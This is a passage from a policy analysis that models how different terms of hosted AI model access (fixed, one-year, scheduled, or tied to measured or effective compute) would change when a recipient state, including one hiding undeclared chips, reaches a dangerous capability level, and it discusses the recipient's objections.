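Multiplying the 3.9-fold saving from better experiments by the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency risks double counting, because better experiments are one of the ways in which efficiency improves. If the recipient needs an experiment only to find a method that someone else is about to publish, it can save that compute only once, either by designing the experiment well or by waiting for the paper. Recent growth in efficiency also already includes work by research agents at leading laboratories.

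The last column of the table therefore gives a range. The earlier date comes from treating the two effects as entirely separate and multiplying them. The later date comes from treating them as the same improvement and counting only the one that brings the dangerous model sooner. The actual date is probably between the two.

The other assumptions are the same in every row. The recipient cheats from the first day, all access is hosted, and Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.8 keep their advantages of 3.9 and 1.4 over the best open model. Undeclared chips stay undetected. Under short terms, the provider refuses the first renewal after a year.

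| Design | Access the recipient gets | 100,000 chips, methods unchanged | 50,000 more undeclared, methods unchanged | 50,000 more undeclared, efficiency tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access, for comparison | None | Not during the agreement | Not during the agreement | 17 months |
| Fixed, no end date | Newest model throughout | 20 months | 13 months | 9–13 months |
| Fixed, one-year term | Newest model for a year, then none | 25 months | 13 months | 9–13 months |
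| Schedule | Older model for two years, then the newest | 35 months | 28 months | 14–17 months |
| Tied to measured compute | Older model throughout | Not during the agreement | 29 months | 14–17 months |
| Tied to effective compute | Older model until its adjusted stock passes 122,000 chips | Not during the agreement | 29 months | 17 months |

A one-year term barely helps. Using only its declared chips, the recipient does almost 90% of the experiments before the first renewal. If it also uses its undeclared chips, it finishes all the experiments in nine months and needs only its own chips for the final run.

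Terms tied to measured compute do better mainly because they offer less. A fixed agreement that never shared anything newer than Opus 4.8 would produce the same three results. Tying the terms to compute changes the outcome only if the recipient adds chips that the provider can see, in which case the recipient would lose access to the older model.

If efficiency triples, no terms of access can keep the recipient below the danger level, because it would reach that level in 17 months without any access. Depending on the agreement's design, access could bring that date forward by up to eight months. Delaying it beyond 17 months would require reducing the recipient's chips or restricting its research, and the recipient will want more in return for that added restraint.

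A provider that cares mainly about its lead would draw a different conclusion from the table, because sharing an older model preserves most of that lead. The provider has ten times as many declared chips as the recipient. If it keeps Opus 5.5 to itself while the recipient uses GLM 5.3, its advantage in experiments is about 39 to 1. Sharing Opus 4.8 reduces that to about 27 to 1, and sharing Opus 5.5 reduces it to 10 to 1. These ratios exaggerate the effect on what either side can achieve, because the final scores in TasteVal differed much less than the multipliers.

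### The recipient's objections

A recipient would have good reasons to resist tied terms. Hospitals, banks and universities use the same chips as AI laboratories, so a limit on the total penalises ordinary economic growth. Suppose the illustrative recipient uses 60,000 chips for research and 40,000 to serve customers. If customer demand rises to 65,000 chips, the recipient's total passes 122,000 and it loses the older model, even though its research has not grown.

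The provider could exempt chips that serve customers, but inspectors would struggle to verify that those chips do nothing else. The provider might reasonably offer a recipient the choice between a low compute limit without intrusive inspection and a higher limit with it.

Terms tied to effective compute face a stronger objection, because the recipient can lose access without doing anything. Most new methods come from other laboratories, including the provider's. If efficiency tripled each year, a recipient that wanted to keep the older model for three years would have to give up all but about 4,500 of its 100,000 chips. Few states would agree to give up so much computing power because of progress made elsewhere.

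The recipient would also worry that the provider could change the standard for ending access. Whoever chooses the efficiency estimate, the danger level or the test can decide when access ends, and the provider has a commercial and military interest in each choice. Setting the rate in the agreement would prevent this, but the tied terms would then become a schedule based on a forecast again. An independent body could make these choices instead, as long as neither party could block its decisions.

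A recipient would probably also want to continue some of its own research as insurance, because the provider can end hosted access in a day and rebuilding a research programme may take years. Stafford and Trager suggest that a pact could permit work in related areas that did not come too close to the forbidden breakthrough. This work would preserve the recipient's ability to retaliate if the provider stopped sharing, but it would also keep together the people and equipment the recipient would need to break the agreement.
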